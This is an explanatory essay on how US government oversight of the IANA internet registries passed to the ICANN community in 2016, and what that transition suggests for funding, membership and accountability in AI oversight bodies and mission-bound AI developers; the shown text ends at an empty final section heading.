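# Transferring oversight of critical infrastructure from a government to a community, and lessons for AI institutions

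## What the US government gave up in 2016, and who took it over

The Internet depends on a few central registries. They record who runs each top-level domain, such as .com or .ca, which part of the world holds each block of numeric addresses, and what the codes in Internet protocols mean. Engineers call the upkeep of these registries the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit corporation in California, has been responsible for them since about the start of 1999. From February 2000 it did the work under contract to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce. In March 2014 NTIA announced that it meant to withdraw. It did so on 1 October 2016, and oversight passed to a community of companies, engineers, user groups and governments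 that works through ICANN. The two and a half years in between are called the IANA stewardship transition, or simply the transition.

People disagreed at the time about how much NTIA had been doing, and therefore about how much had to replace it. Some thought it gave little more than routine approval, while others thought it was the only outside check on a body with a worldwide monopoly.

### The three functions

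*Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight* (2016) describes the functions for lay readers. It is a legal opinion that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency, wrote for Congress.

The numbers function covers IP addresses, the numeric labels that devices use to find one another. GAO's website, for instance, had the address 161.203.16.77. ICANN gives large blocks of addresses to five regional registries. Each registry serves a part of the world and divides its blocks further, and eventually an Internet provider assigns an address to a customer.

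The names function covers the top level of the domain name system, which turns a memorable name, such as www.gao.gov, into a numeric address. The top level is the part of the name after the last dot. A public list, the root zone file, holds every top-level domain (more than 1,400 in 2016) and the addresses of the servers that answer for it. If the operator of .ca replaces one of its servers, somebody has to update the .ca entry in the root zone, or some queries for Canadian sites will go to a machine that no longer answers.

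The protocol parameters function covers the values that let two machines read a message the same way. One example is the port number, which marks the service a message is for. Browsers and web servers use port 443 for encrypted pages. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open community of network designers and operators, writes the standards, and ICANN keeps the public database of the values those standards use.

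Each IANA function has its own customers, who also set its policy. During the transition, these groups were called the three operational communities: names, numbers and protocol parameters. ICANN applies their decisions, and its board has no authority to change policy for the IANA functions on its own, according to NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016). No government requires networks to use the registries. GAO explains that the registries work because users agree to follow common standards, and a device that departs from those standards risks losing contact with the others.

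### One change to the root zone, before and after

In slides from December 2014, NTIA (2014) used an invented domain, .ntia, to show how the system processed a change. In the example, the domain's operator wants to replace the name server NS2.NTIA with NS4.NTIA. Before October 2016, such a request took four steps.

1. The operator sent the request to ICANN, which reviewed it, ran technical tests and asked the domain's registered contacts to confirm it.
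2. ICANN sent NTIA an automated, digitally signed email with a summary of the change. A copy went to Verisign, the American company that runs .com and also maintains the root zone file.
3. NTIA verified the notification and authorised Verisign to proceed.
4. Verisign ran its own technical checks, edited the file and placed it on distribution servers, where the operators of the 13 root servers could fetch it.

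NTIA handled the third step. It checked that the message had arrived securely, contained the standard information, included ICANN's certification that it had followed its procedures, and asked for authorisation. If NTIA was not satisfied, the request went back for clarification, as ICANN's *Simplified Flow Chart for Registry Changes at IANA* shows. To check the procedures, NTIA looked for ICANN's own certification rather than auditing whether ICANN had followed them. When a request would create a top-level domain or give an existing one to a new operator, NTIA also received a report from ICANN beforehand and read it for completeness and errors.

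In November 2014, NTIA handled 47 changes to the root zone file, 30 changes to a companion database of contact details, and 22 requests to create or reassign domains. It answered all of them within 24 hours. NTIA called this role "clerical and administrative", though it had a reason to understate the role because it was trying to give it up. GAO, which took no position on the merits of the transition, also reported that NTIA authorised changes without judging their content. Rosenzweig, a sceptic who had urged the Senate to insist on a trial period before the government gave up oversight permanently, writes in *The IANA Transition at Five* (2021) that NTIA seldom used its power of review.

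The check originally applied to Network Solutions, not ICANN. GAO traces it to October 1998, when NTIA amended its agreement with the company, which edited the root zone at the time and which Verisign later bought. The amendment required Network Solutions to get NTIA's "written direction" before making or rejecting any change. A former NTIA official told GAO that one motive was fear that the company might try to take control of the root zone.

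The third step, NTIA's authorisation, ended in October 2016. IANA's *Root Zone Change Request Process* (2013), last revised three weeks before the handover, describes a sequence with no government step: a first review, technical tests, confirmation by the domain's contacts, a manual review by staff, a second round of tests and implementation. Verisign's part continued under a new agreement with ICANN. The working group for the names community had proposed dropping NTIA's authorisation without replacing it, because it judged that the step added little to the security of the root zone. It also proposed that ICANN's board take over a less visible NTIA job, approving changes to the design of the root zone system itself, and act on the recommendations of a standing committee with the right technical expertise.

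### The contract behind the check

NTIA's main power over ICANN was deciding who would get the next contract each time the current one expired. It awarded five contracts, in 2000, 2001, 2003, 2006 and 2012, at no cost to the government. The transition took two years to plan because NTIA was giving up this power as well as the authorisation step.

NTIA used this power in the last of these awards. It opened a tender in November 2011 and cancelled it the following March because no proposal had "met the requirements requested by the global community", according to the notice in CircleID's *Department of Commerce Cancels IANA Contract RFP* (2012). The rejected proposals included one from ICANN, which had done the job for more than a decade. NTIA's *Extension of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) Functions Contract* (2012) kept ICANN in the role while the agency prepared to run the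 tender again. The extension was for six months, according to iTnews' *ICANN's grip over IANA in danger*. ICANN won the second tender in July 2012. GAO counts 18 tasks beyond the core functions in the new contract, compared with eight in the previous two contracts combined. The 18 tasks included performance standards for each function and a procedure for customer complaints, and NTIA had added many of them because the community wanted ICANN to be more accountable.

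Mueller (2012), a scholar of Internet governance, attacked the cancellation on the day of NTIA's notice as bad for the independence of ICANN's policy-making and crippling to its programme for new top-level domains. His objection is good evidence that NTIA's influence extended beyond the contract's terms. The contract covered only the registries, but a threat to move them elsewhere could unsettle everything ICANN did. ICANN's background paper on its accountability reforms similarly describes how people had seen the contract since 1998 as a backstop for the whole organisation's conduct.

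NTIA's authority over ICANN had limits. NTIA turned down every bidder for the contract but then left the registries with one of them, ICANN, and never gave the contract to anyone else. ICANN had already carried out the functions without a formal government contract for some 14 months before the first one was signed. NTIA maintains that it never had a regulator's legal authority over ICANN and played no part in its daily running. Rosenzweig calls the authority "arguably vast, or limited, depending on your perspective", which seems fair if one separates the daily check from the power to choose another operator. That power mattered a great deal, mostly because NTIA hardly ever had to use it, while the daily check mattered little.

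Some members of Congress feared that the government was giving away American property, which the Constitution allows only Congress to do. In response, GAO wrote an opinion that found no government patent, copyright or trademark in the root zone file. It doubted that the file was anyone's property, since it is public and nobody has a right to exclude others from it. The government did own a right to ICANN's continued work, but only until the contract ended, so letting the contract expire would not dispose of any property. NTIA also had to amend its separate agreement with Verisign to remove the authorisation step. That agreement covers other services as well, and GAO expected the rest of it to stay in force in some form.

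### From announcement to expiry

The government had intended to give up oversight much earlier. In July 1997, President Clinton ordered the Department of Commerce to support private management of the domain name system, and NTIA's June 1998 policy statement described the agency's role as temporary. People involved at the time told GAO they had expected to finish the transition in 1999 or 2000.

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it would complete the plan and asked ICANN to convene the interested parties to draft a proposal. The proposal needed broad community support, and it had to meet four conditions:

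- It had to support and enhance the multistakeholder model, in which businesses, engineers, civil society and governments reach decisions together by open consensus.
- It had to keep the domain name system secure, stable and resilient. NTIA later explained that this meant, among other things, no single point at which the system could fail or fall under one party's control.
- It had to meet the needs and expectations of those who use the IANA services, with clear standards for how promptly and reliably the operator works.
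- It had to maintain the openness of the Internet, so that nobody could turn the registries into a means of interfering with expression or the flow of information.

NTIA added a refusal. It would not accept any plan that put a government-led or intergovernmental organisation in its place.

The work had two tracks. The first was run by a coordination group of 30 people from 13 communities, which formed in July 2014. In September it asked each operational community for a plan covering its own function. The numbers and protocol parameters communities delivered theirs in January 2015. The names community delivered its plan in June and made it conditional on reforms to ICANN. The second track, the Cross Community Working Group on Enhancing ICANN Accountability (CCWG-Accountability), handled those reforms and first met in December 2014. The contract was due to expire on 30 September 2015, before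 either track would finish, so NTIA extended it by a year.

ICANN's board sent the combined proposal to NTIA on 10 March 2016. By NTIA's count, it had taken more than 26,000 working hours, 33,000 mailing-list messages, and 600 meetings and calls. NTIA reported on 9 June that the proposal met its conditions. Congress had barred the agency from spending money to give up its role before the end of September, and NTIA could extend the contract on its own for up to three more years, so the date of the handover was uncertain until very late. On Friday 30 September, a judge in Texas rejected a last challenge from four attorneys general. Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector* reports that the contract expired at midnight.

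### Who holds ICANN to account now

A board of directors governs ICANN, and seven groups make policy for it or advise it. Three are supporting organisations, which develop policy for generic domains such as .com, country domains such as .ca, and IP addresses, respectively. The other four are advisory committees. The Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) had 110 governments as members in 2016. The At-Large Advisory Committee represents individual Internet users, and two technical committees advise on security and on the root servers.

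None of these bodies inherited NTIA's position. The designers of the transition divided the work of holding ICANN to account among several safeguards:

- The community won its main reforms in advance, while NTIA could still refuse to leave.
- ICANN set up an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), to perform the IANA functions, so that the names community could replace the operator if it failed.
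- Five of the seven groups, all but the two technical committees, form the Empowered Community, a legal body with a fixed list of powers over the board.
- An Independent Review Process (IRP) lets a panel from outside ICANN decide whether the board has broken ICANN's own rules.
- CCWG-Accountability wrote stress tests, scenarios of failure against which it checked whether the new rules would let the community respond.
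- NTIA's refusal of a government-led successor ruled out the most obvious replacement for one government, which was several.

Two kinds of AI institution might borrow from this list. The first is an AI oversight body, which sets standards for AI developers, tests their systems or audits them. The UK's AI Security Institute is a public example, and METR is a private one. The second is a mission-bound AI developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic whose legal structure is supposed to hold it to a public purpose. A safeguard that suits one may do little for the other, because an oversight body has to stay independent of its funders and the developers it examines, while a mission-bound developer needs someone with the power to hold its directors to the mission.

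## How IANA's work and community differ from those of AI oversight

The designers of the IANA transition had several advantages. Anyone could inspect the registries, and the rules for changing them came from outside IANA's staff. The main users had worked together for years, domain fees funded the work, and nearly everyone wanted one consistent set of records. AI oversight starts with few of these advantages, so a safeguard that worked for IANA may have worked because of the nature of IANA's task rather than the safeguard's design.

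### Checking a registry entry and checking a safety claim

IANA publishes lists of the changes it makes to the root zone. The list for February 2026, in its *Root Operations Audit Report* (2026), shows that IANA removed one DS record each from .xbox, .bing, .microsoft and several other domains on 2 February. A DS record is a fingerprint of the cryptographic key a domain's operator uses to sign its data, and an operator may remove one after switching to a new key. Each line of the list gives the domain, the change, the outcome and the date, with a reason if IANA did not complete the request.

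An outsider can test such a line in seconds, without permission, by asking a root server for the DS records of .xbox. The answer comes with a digital signature, which software can trace back to a single key at the top of the system. According to ICANN (2026), this key is used to verify that an answer is genuine and that nobody altered it on the way. ICANN planned to replace the key on 11 October 2026 and published the new one well ahead so that network operators could prepare.

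A valid signature shows only that the root's managers published the record, not that the request came from the right people. When IANA gives a country's domain to a new operator, outsiders depend on IANA's account of who was entitled to it. But requests to create or reassign domains are the smaller part of the work, making up about a fifth of what NTIA handled in November 2014.

Routine work is also easy to measure, because the people who depend on it can set a time limit for each kind of request and count how often the operator misses it. Periodic reviews then cover the whole record. The latest review for the names community produced four recommendations, which ICANN's board approved in September 2025, according to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*.

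When an external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests AI models, reports that a model will not help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, there is no master record to check the report against. The claim is a prediction about what the model will do for future users, who will word their requests in ways the tester did not think of and may use software that did not exist at the time of the test.

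Testing reduces the uncertainty slowly. If a tester makes *n* independent attempts to get dangerous help and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of *n* failures in a row. After 10,000 failed attempts, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, so if people made a million such requests a day, about 300 might succeed. This estimate holds only if real attackers behave like the tester, and a determined attacker will look for whatever the tester missed.

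Two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether an AI model is safe, because that also depends on how much risk is acceptable and who bears it. A third party trying to resolve the disagreement would need enough computing time to repeat the tests, as well as the same version of the model and the same safeguards, which the developer controls. If the developer updates the model a month later, the evaluators will have tested a version that customers no longer use.

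Models with openly published weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) are a partial exception. Anyone can download one and rerun a test, but they can also retrain it afterwards and remove the behaviour that the test found. For closed models, an AI oversight body can publish its methods and ask a second evaluator to repeat the tests. This would help, but the public would still have to trust experts who were given access by the developer.

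### How much the operator gets to decide

Other groups settle most of the hard questions about the registries that IANA keeps. When engineers need a new value for a protocol, IANA's staff apply the conditions set in the IETF's standards. A company that dislikes the rules for new top-level domains has to argue with the groups in ICANN that made them. IANA continues to process requests in the meantime, and its mistakes are fairly easy to recognize.

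An AI evaluator has no such supply of finished policy. It has to decide which dangers to look for, which tests reveal them, what score should cause alarm, and how much credit to give a developer's safeguards. A legislature could settle some of this in advance, but hardly all of it, since new models bring dangers that the law did not list. The directors of a mission-bound developer have even more latitude, because a purpose such as benefiting humanity is compatible with either releasing a model next week or shelving it.

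In February 2026, Chris McElroy, a veteran of several Internet governance working groups, published *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* on CircleID, a site for the domain industry. The article is a list of 21 questions about what AI can learn from ICANN. He observes that ICANN had a strictly narrow mission, and asks whether an AI body could survive if it tried to govern both the models and what society does with them. In another question, he assumes that technical coordination bodies inevitably become proxies for disputes about content and politics.

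"Inevitably" is too strong. Mueller, whose book *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* tells the history of the transition, points to ICANN's refusal to remove Russian domains after the invasion of Ukraine, according to Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*. But ICANN could easily stay neutral in that case by leaving the entries alone, whereas an evaluator who declines to judge a disputed AI model in effect lets its developer decide.

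McElroy's grievances also show that the narrow mission belonged to IANA more than to ICANN. He still resents that ICANN invited companies to apply, at about $180,000 each, for top-level domains that other people had already created in rival naming systems. That bitter dispute was about policy, not the clerical work of adding the winners to the root zone.

### Users who had organised, and who could leave

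The numbers and protocol communities wrote their transition plans in only about four months because they had mailing lists, regular meetings and accepted ways of reaching a decision long before anyone mentioned a transition. They could also threaten to switch to another provider, and the contracts described two sections later strengthened their right to do so.

The users of an AI oversight body are less obvious than IANA's. Developers submit models to it, governments and corporate customers read its findings, and the public lives with the consequences if it is wrong. Developers hurt by a strict evaluator may want a more lenient one, whereas regional address registries hurt by IANA's errors want IANA to be more accurate.

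The IETF's freedom to move its registry gives IANA a reason to do good work, but letting developers move their models to another evaluator would give the first one a reason to go easy on them. An AI institution that copied the arrangement would do better to give the freedom to leave to those who rely on the findings. A government or an insurer, for instance, could stop accepting reports from an evaluator that had missed something serious.

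### Who would belong to an AI community

McElroy describes the early Internet community as largely academic and technical, and the AI community as largely corporate and proprietary. In a reply below the article, Mark Datysgeld called this a US view that focuses on a few famous companies. He argued that much of the progress in language models comes from academic and open research, with large contributions from China. He conceded that it would be right to ask a narrower question about who has decisive control over the training, release and evaluation of the most advanced models.

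McElroy has the stronger argument on that narrower question. Anyone who wanted a say in the IANA transition could join a mailing list and read the same documents as everybody else. But people who want a say about an unreleased AI model need its developer's permission to see it, and may have to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The experts who see the model then know things they cannot tell the rest of the community, so the rest cannot judge whether the experts are right.

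Cost further limits who can take part in AI oversight. IETF participants mostly needed time and knowledge, but training an advanced model, or repeating a large set of tests on one, takes computing power that few universities can buy. McElroy therefore wonders whether AI is heading for governance by only large companies and large states.

Rivalry among AI developers is a separate obstacle that more openness would not remove. The five regional address registries each serve their own part of the world, so they lose little by telling one another how they work. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. A developer that frankly describes a failed safeguard may help a competitor, and an agreement among competitors to slow down may attract scrutiny from competition authorities.

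Each of the possible members brings a difficulty:

- **Developers** know most about the models, but the body exists to judge them.
- **Independent researchers** can check the developers' claims, though many depend on those same companies for access, grants or their next job.
- **Users** range from hospitals to teenagers and have no organisation in common. A business customer may also prefer a more capable model to a more cautious one.
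- **The affected public** includes people who never use AI at all, such as a worker whose employer replaces her or the victim of a fraud. Nobody has an obvious right to speak for them.

ICANN also had trouble representing the public. Its committee for individual Internet users can represent only a tiny part of the world's users, and McElroy calls civil society's role in Internet governance "a decorative layer". This did limited harm in the case of the registries, because ordinary users and network operators both want addresses to work. In AI, users and operators may well want different things, so weak representation of the public would do more harm.

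Many people want a say in AI governance. Before the first UN dialogue on the subject, planned for July 2026, a single round of online consultations drew 368 requests to speak, and the UN secretariat received more than 1,500 written contributions. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a scholar of Internet governance, gives these figures in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*. These participants can comment on a draft, but they would need a formal membership, voting rules and some continuity before they could dismiss a director.

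### Where the money comes from

People who register a domain name pay for it every year, and part of the money reaches ICANN. Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford who answered McElroy in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, traces this income to the uniqueness of names. Only one customer can hold a given name, so somebody has to keep track of who holds it and can charge for doing so. Mok adds that besides paying for the technical work, the fees support the open, bottom-up policy process and help people from outside the industry take part in it.

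In CircleID's *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?*, Michael Palage, a lawyer involved with ICANN for more than 25 years, puts its annual budget at about $170 million. That covers all of ICANN's work, including the registries. ICANN's budget meant the community did not have to find a new funder when the government withdrew in 2016, and NTIA had paid nothing for the IANA contract in any case.

Nobody owes an oversight body a fee like ICANN's when they use an AI model. The body can ask a government for money, but then a new minister can cut its budget. It can charge the developers it examines, but it may come to depend on pleasing them. Donors don't create that conflict, but they may lose interest. A compulsory levy on developers, collected by an independent agency using a formula, would come closest to ICANN's fees. Creating the levy would take a law, so a body that wanted independence from government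 would first need government to set up its funding.

ICANN's funding has some of this problem too, because the companies that sell domain names collect the fees and pass them on to ICANN, whose contracts govern their conduct. But this income does not depend on a yearly political decision.

### Why everyone wants one root and nobody wants one AI

If two networks used different lists of top-level domains, the same web address could lead to a bank's site on one and a stranger's on the other. Each network therefore gains by using the same list as the others. Karl Auerbach, a former ICANN director, argues in a comment on Palage's article that competing root systems can work, provided they all carry the common domains with identical contents. So networks have to agree on the data, but rival organisations could in principle serve it.

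An example with invented numbers shows how much easier this makes cooperation. Suppose two networks each gain 10 points if they choose the same list and nothing if they choose different ones. Once they share a list, neither gains by switching. Now suppose two AI developers choose between thorough and hasty testing. If both are thorough, each gains 8. If only one is hasty, it reaches the market first and gains 10, while the other gains 3. If both are hasty, each gains 5. Each developer therefore gains more by being hasty, whatever the other does (10 against 8, or 5 against 3), even though both would be better off if both were thorough. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

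Real developers also worry about lawsuits and reputation, so the incentives are seldom this stark. In this example, a 3-point penalty for hasty testing would make thorough testing the better choice in every case, at 8 points against 7 or 3 against 2, but somebody would need the power to impose it. A registry can do without that power. IANA never had to punish anyone for using the wrong list, because anyone who used it was already worse off.

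*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) uses graduated sanctions in the prisoner's dilemma as a worked example. Harré draws on Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries without a state or private owner in charge. In Harré's terms, her rules change the structure of an interaction so that people benefit from cooperating. He also uses a model from evolutionary biology in which competition within a group may favor selfishness, while competition between groups often favors cooperation.

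Ostrom's followers call a system polycentric when several decision-making centres share the work. The label partly fits IANA, since three communities make policy separately and one operator carries it out. It fits AI less well. Harré mostly discusses people and AI agents inside companies, where a manager can change the rules. Rival companies have no common manager, and Ostrom's rules require members to know who belongs and to see what the others are doing.

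Mok writes that people in the 1990s aspired to "one world, one Internet", but that no sane person now wants one world with one AI. Governments see separate national Internets as a danger, but they want more suppliers of AI and see separate national AI systems as a way to protect their languages and autonomy.

McElroy says "AI has no root" and asks whether that makes AI harder or easier to govern. Datysgeld answers that it makes capture harder. Domain names work everywhere only if everybody uses the same root, so whoever controls the root controls a great deal. AI users don't have to share a language model. They can copy published weights, retrain them and run them on a home graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory, out of reach of any policy they dislike.

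The same fact makes oversight harder, because a body that controls no shared resource has nothing to withhold from a developer that ignores it. Datysgeld says governments might still apply pressure through, for example, the supply of computing power and the large distribution platforms, but he expects people to find ways around it. His argument is strong for models already on hard drives around the world, but weaker for the most expensive new systems, whose developers need many chips and a legal market to sell in.

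### Was the Internet lucky?

Mok borrows a Chinese saying to attribute the transfer of Internet oversight to the right time, the right place and the right people. The Internet was changing from an academic network into a commercial one. It began in a country whose government wanted to hand over the network's administration, and it had pioneers such as Vint Cerf, Bob Kahn and Jon Postel, along with hundreds of others who argued on mailing lists about how to run it. With AI, in his account, companies are in control from the start, and governments are either helping them or trying to control them. He dismisses the international AI summits as roadshows in search of investment.

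Kleinwächter puts more weight on world politics. When ICANN began in 1998, he writes, people increasingly believed that globalisation would replace contests between states with arrangements from which everyone could gain. Contests between the great powers have since returned. UN members still reaffirmed the multistakeholder approach to the Internet in December 2025, but more than a dozen states expressed dissatisfaction with the text. The United States, which had offered in 2014 to give up its oversight of IANA, voted in February 2026 against the appointment of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. That same month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

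Mueller's history shows that the 1990s did not make the transfer easy. The informal system run by researchers had failed to cope with commercial disputes, and the plan to end American oversight set off what Georgia Tech calls a political firestorm in Washington. "What seemed small and technical turned out to be very big and political," he writes. He still judges the outcome moderately happy, and concludes that people frightened of AI should not assume that states are the best answer, because states turn technologies into weapons and favor surveillance. He would also consider industry self-regulation, multistakeholder bodies and new cross-border arrangements.

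ICANN is good evidence that a body outside government can run something important for a decade. It is less useful for judging whether such a body could restrain powerful companies, which was never IANA's job. Self-regulation seems the weakest of Mueller's suggestions because AI lacks the common interest in consistency that made IANA's registries largely self-enforcing.

Others doubt that ICANN deserves imitation at all. McElroy suggests that its accountability was "mostly performative", while Mok rejects the word but concedes flaws. An applicant for the .africa domain won a case against ICANN but never got the domain. The applicant replied to Mok in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that even winners often got no real remedy. The applicant has an obvious interest, but the cases are on the public record and are discussed again under independent review.

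Mok thinks AI governance can still learn from IANA without a perfect analogy. The lesson he would keep is the sharing of power from the bottom up, which he finds nowhere in AI governance today. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), the committee that oversees the overall design of the Internet's standards, has also called for multistakeholder approaches to AI, according to CADE's *IAB submits input to the WSIS+20 Elements Paper*. In October 2026, the IAB warned that a plan from the Internet's own technical community could discredit the multistakeholder model.

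### The root server dispute

That plan concerns the root servers, which publish copies of the root zone file and answer queries about it. Twelve organisations run the 13 named root servers, with Verisign running two. Self-government should be easier for these operators than for other technical communities, because they all serve the same file and do not compete for customers.

The root server operators have run the service very well. ICANN's security committee, SSAC (2025), praises their "exemplary uptime record" and the independence of their systems from one another. Auerbach recalls that the operators introduced anycast, which lets many machines in different places answer at one address, without telling ICANN or asking for its consent. He thinks it may have been the most important improvement in the root's reliability.

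The root server operators have made much slower progress on holding one another to account. The IANA transition prompted their advisory committee at ICANN to ask in 2015 who held the operators accountable, and for what. ICANN's slides *The Root Server System Governance Structure* (2026) list two more questions from that year: how the operators ensured continuity of service, and who their stakeholders were. The committee proposed a governance model in 2018. ICANN's board spent about 18 months deciding how to respond, partly because the operators were not part of ICANN. A working group then took over, and ICANN reconstituted it in 2022.

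The Root Server System Governance Working Group agreed on its report on 18 February 2026, after 59 teleconferences, ten ICANN meetings and four workshops since 2022, its chair told the board (Verd 2026, *Root Server System Governance Working Group (GWG) Deliverables*). It also settled on 52 principles: 20 on the balance of powers, 17 on appointing and removing operators, and 15 on money. Three weeks later, Verd presented the work remotely to ICANN's Mumbai meeting and pointed out that the operators still govern themselves and answer to no entity above them (ICANN 2026, *Presenting the Functional Model for Root Server System Governance*).

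The report proposes a council with 24 votes. Each of the 12 operators would have one, and the registries for generic domains and for country domains would have six each. RIPE NCC (2025), the regional address registry that runs one of the root servers, lists three more members without a vote, from the IETF, IANA and the company that maintains the root zone file. ICANN's *GAC Meeting with the RSSAC* (2026) records that the operators hold all 12 votes on the present advisory committee, so the proposed council is a real concession. However, with half the votes, the operators acting together could block any motion that needed a majority, including a motion to remove one of them.

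The council would be set up in three phases and would have no authority until the third. Verd stressed that the report does not specify how to remove an operator. The council would work out that procedure later, with the operators voting. When a participant asked what would happen if some operators refused to join, he said the question was outside the group's remit and the board would have to consider it.

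Palage had made a different argument against the plan shortly before the Mumbai meeting. NASA, the US Defense Department and the US Army's research laboratory each run one of the 13 root servers. He wrote that a council under a California nonprofit would be able to strip the military of its role in critical national infrastructure, and that the Trump administration might respond with an executive order to reclaim the IANA functions.

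Verd's account partly answers this objection, since no removal procedure exists yet and the American agencies would help write one. But the council's planned functions include appointing and removing operators, so Palage is right about where the plan leads. The executive order is his speculation. Auerbach raised a more basic doubt in a comment below the article. He knew of no legal relationship between ICANN and the operators. The only way he could think of to pressure them was to restrict their access to the root zone file, and he expected them to resent that and perhaps fight it in court.

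The technical bodies had already disagreed about the model during a public consultation in 2025. The SSAC supported it. The regional address registries, which the plan gave no seats of their own, described their joint organisation as "an essential stakeholder" in a submission in ICANN's *Public Comment* (2025). The IAB (2025) found that the draft did not do enough to carry out the 2018 advice, and asked for a new round of review at each of the three phases.

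A year later the IAB was much blunter. It wrote to ICANN's board on 15 October 2026 that the council could not hold the operators to account, while the plan offered them built-in funding and a virtual guarantee that they would keep their positions. The German trade newsletter Domain Brief reported the letter in *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server*. The IAB wants six changes before anyone sets up the council. It asks for seats for Internet users, governments, the address registries and the standards bodies, with equal weight for the operators, the domain registries and the other groups. It says no organisation should vote twice, as Verisign might, since it runs both root servers and .com. It also wants an independent panel to hear appeals over the appointment, suspension or removal of an operator, and the wider community to have the same kind of control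 over the council as it has over ICANN's board.

The IAB also insists on binding funding arrangements before the council exists. The working group had put off many objections to later phases, and the IAB does not trust those phases to deal with them. CCWG-Accountability reasoned similarly when it demanded reforms before NTIA left.

The root server operators have provided good service for decades and have no trade secrets to protect from one another in this work, yet 11 years after the question was first raised, they have no agreed way to remove an operator. Technical communities govern themselves easily when the task is keeping a service running. A council of AI developers deciding whether a member's new model was too dangerous to release would have to judge one of its own, which the root server operators have found hard, and its members would also be competitors.

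The plan was on the agenda for the ICANN board's October 2026 workshop in Bali. According to CircleID's preview, *ICANN Board to Review New gTLD Round Milestones, Root Server Governance*, staff were to present timelines and possible safeguards. The preview did not indicate that the board would approve the model there.

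## Winning reforms before the government lets go

In 2016, ICANN's board accepted reforms that it would probably have refused at another time. The board wanted the American contract to end, and NTIA would end it only under a proposal with broad community support, so the community could withhold that support until the board accepted the reforms. The names community made the threat in writing, stating that its plan would "require revision" if ICANN failed to carry out any of the accountability reforms as expected.

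A failure to agree would have hurt ICANN more than the community. NTIA would have kept a contract that most of the community had lived with for 15 years, and ICANN would have stayed under the supervision it wanted to escape.

### What had to come first

CCWG-Accountability divided its work into two streams. Work Stream 1 covered the reforms that ICANN had to have in place or committed to before the handover. Work Stream 2 covered subjects that might take longer than the transition.

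The reforms in Work Stream 1 together had to give the community confidence that it could get any later reform carried out if there was consensus for it, "even if it were to encounter ICANN management resistance" or go against ICANN's interests as a corporation. So before the deadline, the group tried to win the powers it would need to get the remaining reforms later.

The draft of August 2015 therefore put the main powers over the board into Work Stream 1, along with a stronger independent review and a set of bylaws that the board could not change alone. Work Stream 2 received a long list of other subjects:

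- limits on ICANN's ability to refuse requests for documents
- a better whistleblower policy and a stronger ombudsman
- the accountability of ICANN's own supporting organisations and advisory committees
- diversity, human rights and the question of jurisdiction
- the detailed rules of procedure for the new independent review

The board resisted the proposed reforms. The first draft, in May 2015, would have made ICANN's constituent groups its legal members, and members of a California nonprofit have rights under state law that the corporation cannot easily take away. The board expressed doubts, and the working group dropped the idea in June, according to ICANNWiki's *CCWG-Accountability Work Stream 1*. The August draft proposed a single member through which the constituent groups would act together. Jones Day, the board's law firm, warned that such a member could amend the bylaws without the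 board's approval, sue ICANN and remove directors without cause. The board opposed this version too and offered an alternative. The people coordinating the wider transition began to worry that the dispute would delay or stop it.

The final design made the community a "designator", with a legal right to appoint and remove directors but not all of a member's other rights. The board won this concession because the community also stood to lose from delay. A presidential election was due in November 2016, and a new administration might not want to give up the contract.

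### The extension, Congress and the states

In August 2015, NTIA extended the contract by one year, so the community did not have to choose between a transition with unfinished reforms and no transition. Because NTIA could extend the contract again, ICANN could not win the argument by waiting for it to expire.

Congress added to the pressure. In June 2015 the House of Representatives voted 378 to 25 for the DOTCOM Act, which would have given Congress 30 legislative days to study the transition plan before NTIA could act on it. The Senate never passed the bill, but the House vote showed NTIA that it would have to defend the final plan before sceptical legislators. The spending ban Congress did pass kept the contract in force while ICANN rewrote its bylaws.

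By September 2016, the remaining opponents wanted to stop the transition rather than improve it. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, tried to add a ban on the transition to a government funding bill, but Congress passed the bill without it. Two days before the contract expired, Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued. Among other things, they repeated the objection about government property and argued that ICANN might restrict speech online. Neither Cruz nor the states won any further reform of ICANN, and they had little to bargain with because they would not accept the transition on any terms.

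### How the two streams turned out

In 2015, CCWG-Accountability estimated that Work Stream 1 would take about nine months to implement. It took less than seven, counting from the board's delivery of the final proposal to NTIA. The board adopted the new bylaws on 27 May 2016, and they were in force on the day of the handover.

Work Stream 2 was much slower. The working group finished its report in June 2018, with about 100 recommendations, and the board adopted them in November 2019, more than three years after the contract had expired. In 2022 ICANN and its community groups were still organising parts of the implementation. The board did not reject the recommendations, so the main loss to the community was the delay.

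This could be because the community lost its leverage when the contract ended, but there are other possible explanations. The group had put subjects into Work Stream 2 because they would take longer. Volunteers who had just spent two years on the transition were tired, and from 2018 the EU's new privacy law took up much of ICANN's attention. Some of the recommendations were also for the community groups to reform themselves, and leverage over the board could not have sped those up.

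The standing panel for independent review is better evidence, because it was important enough to be included in Work Stream 1. The August 2015 draft called for seven permanent panelists, and the 2016 bylaws provided for a standing panel. ICANN met the deadline for the text of the reform, but more than five years after the handover the panel still had no members. The community shares the blame, since it was partly responsible for choosing the panelists.

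On balance, the expiring contract better explains why Work Stream 1 moved quickly than why Work Stream 2 moved slowly. The designers had expected the community's new powers to replace the contract's leverage, but those powers did not do so for minor reforms. The community could remove directors, but threatening to do so over a late whistleblower policy would have been disproportionate.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI

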